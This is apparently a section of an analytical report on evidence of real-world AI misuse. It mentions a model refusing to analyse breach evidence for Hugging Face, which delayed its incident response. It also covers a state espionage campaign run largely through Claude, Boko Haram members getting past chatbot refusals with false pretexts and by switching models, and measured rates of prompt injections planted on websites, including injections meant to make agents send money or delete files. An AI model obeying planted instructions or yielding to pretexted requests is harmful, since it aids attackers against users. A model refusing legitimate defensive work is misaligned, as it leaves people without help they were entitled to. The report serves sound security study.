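Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign. This is the share of labour the group handed to the model. It doesn't measure how much the model added to the group's abilities, because a well-funded state group might have breached the same organisations with more staff and ordinary hacking tools. The campaign is better evidence that AI can save skilled attackers time than that it lets them do something new.

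The public account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking vigilant. But the company also had to admit that spies had fooled its product, so the basic story is believable.

The same kind of claim still worked on Claude when LayerX tried it five months after the method was disclosed.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The best evidence about terrorists comes from 57 face-to-face interviews that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Juelich published the results in July 2026.

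Former members of both main factions said they had used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they asked for help with explosives, captured weapons and battlefield tactics, and reviewed attacks afterwards to see what had gone wrong. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions to these teams or to commanders.

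The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members said this was manageable. Trained users gave false reasons for their questions, such as working on a film. They could also try a different company's model, change accounts or ask for help from trainers linked to Islamic State. Most public tests measure one model at a time, so they may overstate the protection against a group that can try other models until one answers.

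How much the chatbots helped is less certain. Former members said their explosives became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, with fewer fighters. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS International quotes Juelich as writing in the same study that several AI-related improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have, which is hard to reconcile with HSToday's account.

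The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because interviews can show what people believe helped them but not what would have happened without that help. Foreign trainers taught commanders to use AI, and Juelich observes that the same networks have long taught weapons and drone skills. Former members may therefore have credited chatbots with gains that came partly from other training. The claim that Boko Haram used the chatbots and got round some refusals is better supported, because people from two rival factions gave similar accounts.

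Most of the use that Juelich documented dates from 2024. AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since then, and Juelich did not test whether the same tricks work on newer models. But ASIS International reports that AI models refused only 57% of the time when the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism gave them requests based on real terrorism cases.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect a sudden change in terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorists or violent extremists exploiting AI, which shows that the problem is real but not how common it is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that many claims rest on imagined worst cases and predicts that the effects will build up gradually. The Boko Haram interviews fit that view, since the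 group used AI to improve conventional attacks. The interviews don't confirm the fear behind the strongest safeguards, that a jailbroken model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, although some former members were open to using such weapons.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Anyone who runs a website can plant instructions for the AI agents that read it. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies between two and three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by purpose, and people checked the results.

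Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Google sorted most of the genuine injections into pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. Only a small number were attempts to steal data. Others were instructions for an AI agent to delete its user's files, but Google thought the simple example it published was unlikely to work. It found mostly individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes, and few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

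Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for differences in the size of the monthly archives. The malicious category included experiments, so a rise does not necessarily mean more crime.

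The same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani), which describes ten injections it found by searching live websites for similar phrases. One was meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and another to direct a donation to an account chosen by the site. Others were plainly jokes, such as one meant to fill AI summaries with the word "cows". An injection meant to obtain a secret key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

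Sewani concludes that people are using web-based prompt injection as a weapon, and that the similar wording on different sites suggests organised tools. The ten examples show that some people want to misuse other people's agents, but Sewani names no victim and no agent that followed the injected instructions. The similar wording could also mean that site owners copied each other's joke.

A larger study provides the counts that Google and Forcepoint left out. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. On these figures, injections were still very rare, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely" filling up with traps for AI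 agents.

Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections seemed meant to do. Some had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
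| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate, or get a good review | 1,521 |
| Steal information | 13 |

How many of these injections count as malicious depends on the definition. Only 13 were attempts to steal information, and nine of those targeted only a system prompt. Another 157, counted under disruption, were attempts to make an AI system run damaging commands. Together these make up about 1% of the total. Including the attempts at promotion would raise the share to about 11%.

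It is less clear whether the rest of the disruption category should count as attacks. Site operators placed about 78% of all injections on their own sites, and Khodayari and colleagues see the main conflict as between people who publish material and companies that collect it automatically. A site owner who makes an uninvited data collector produce random numbers is interfering with someone else's software, but few people would call that a cyberattack.

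The injections also rarely worked. The researchers chose 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. Closed models followed the planted instruction in five of 800 trials, or 0.6%. Small open-weight models followed it in 4.2% of trials, and in 8% when they received the page as plain text. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

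About two-thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. This suggests that much of what researchers found in 2025 was not part of a sudden increase. It doesn't contradict Google's finding of a rise, which covers later months and only malicious injections.

Demonstrations such as EchoLeak showed that an attacker could use a planted instruction to steal private data from a commercial product. The web searches found that people do plant such instructions, but found almost no evidence that criminals are using them successfully.

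### Misuse without a jailbreak

An attacker may not need to get past safeguards if they can switch to a model that has none, as the Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos logs did. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* argues that attackers freely use unrestricted models while safeguards hinder defenders. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when its main cloud-based model refused to analyse the evidence, delaying the company's response.

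But unrestricted models have drawbacks. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that removing a model's ability to refuse can make it perform worse. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, so attackers who want the most capable model still have a reason to jailbreak a closed one.

Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models. This may partly be because Talos relied heavily on records from assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Someone who runs an open-weight model with different software might leave no such record.

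Some of the hackers also appeared to be using other organisations' AI accounts. A stolen account makes account controls much less useful, because the AI company sees a customer it has already accepted, and if it closes the account, the attacker loses nothing he paid for. The model can still refuse the attacker's requests.

Other requests are too ordinary for safeguards to block. Boko Haram's members asked about vehicle repair and logistics as well as explosives, and a chatbot that refused every question about repairing a motorcycle would turn away millions of people with legitimate questions. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not prevent this kind of help.

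### What the evidence can miss

Recovered logs come from attackers who made mistakes. Careful attackers delete their records or never expose them, so the logs could make attackers as a whole look less skilled than they are. Talos found some very capable operators, but it can't know how many it missed.

Company reports have a different bias, because each company decides which cases to publish. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware research, links 37 labelled groups to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The long list could mean that Claude attracts many attackers, that Anthropic is good at finding them, or that Anthropic is more willing than its competitors to talk about them. A company that published nothing would look safer even if it wasn't. Company reports can also miss misuse of open-weight models, because no company can monitor what people do with them on their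 own computers.

The web searches looked only for known phrases on public pages, so they could miss injections with unusual wording or in other languages. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a website could show a planted instruction only to particular AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. A criminal trying to avoid detection would probably have more reason to do this than a prankster.

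Public web archives also don't contain private email, which carried the attacks in the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak demonstrations. No attacker is known to have used either flaw, but victims might not notice a theft that looks like an assistant's normal work.
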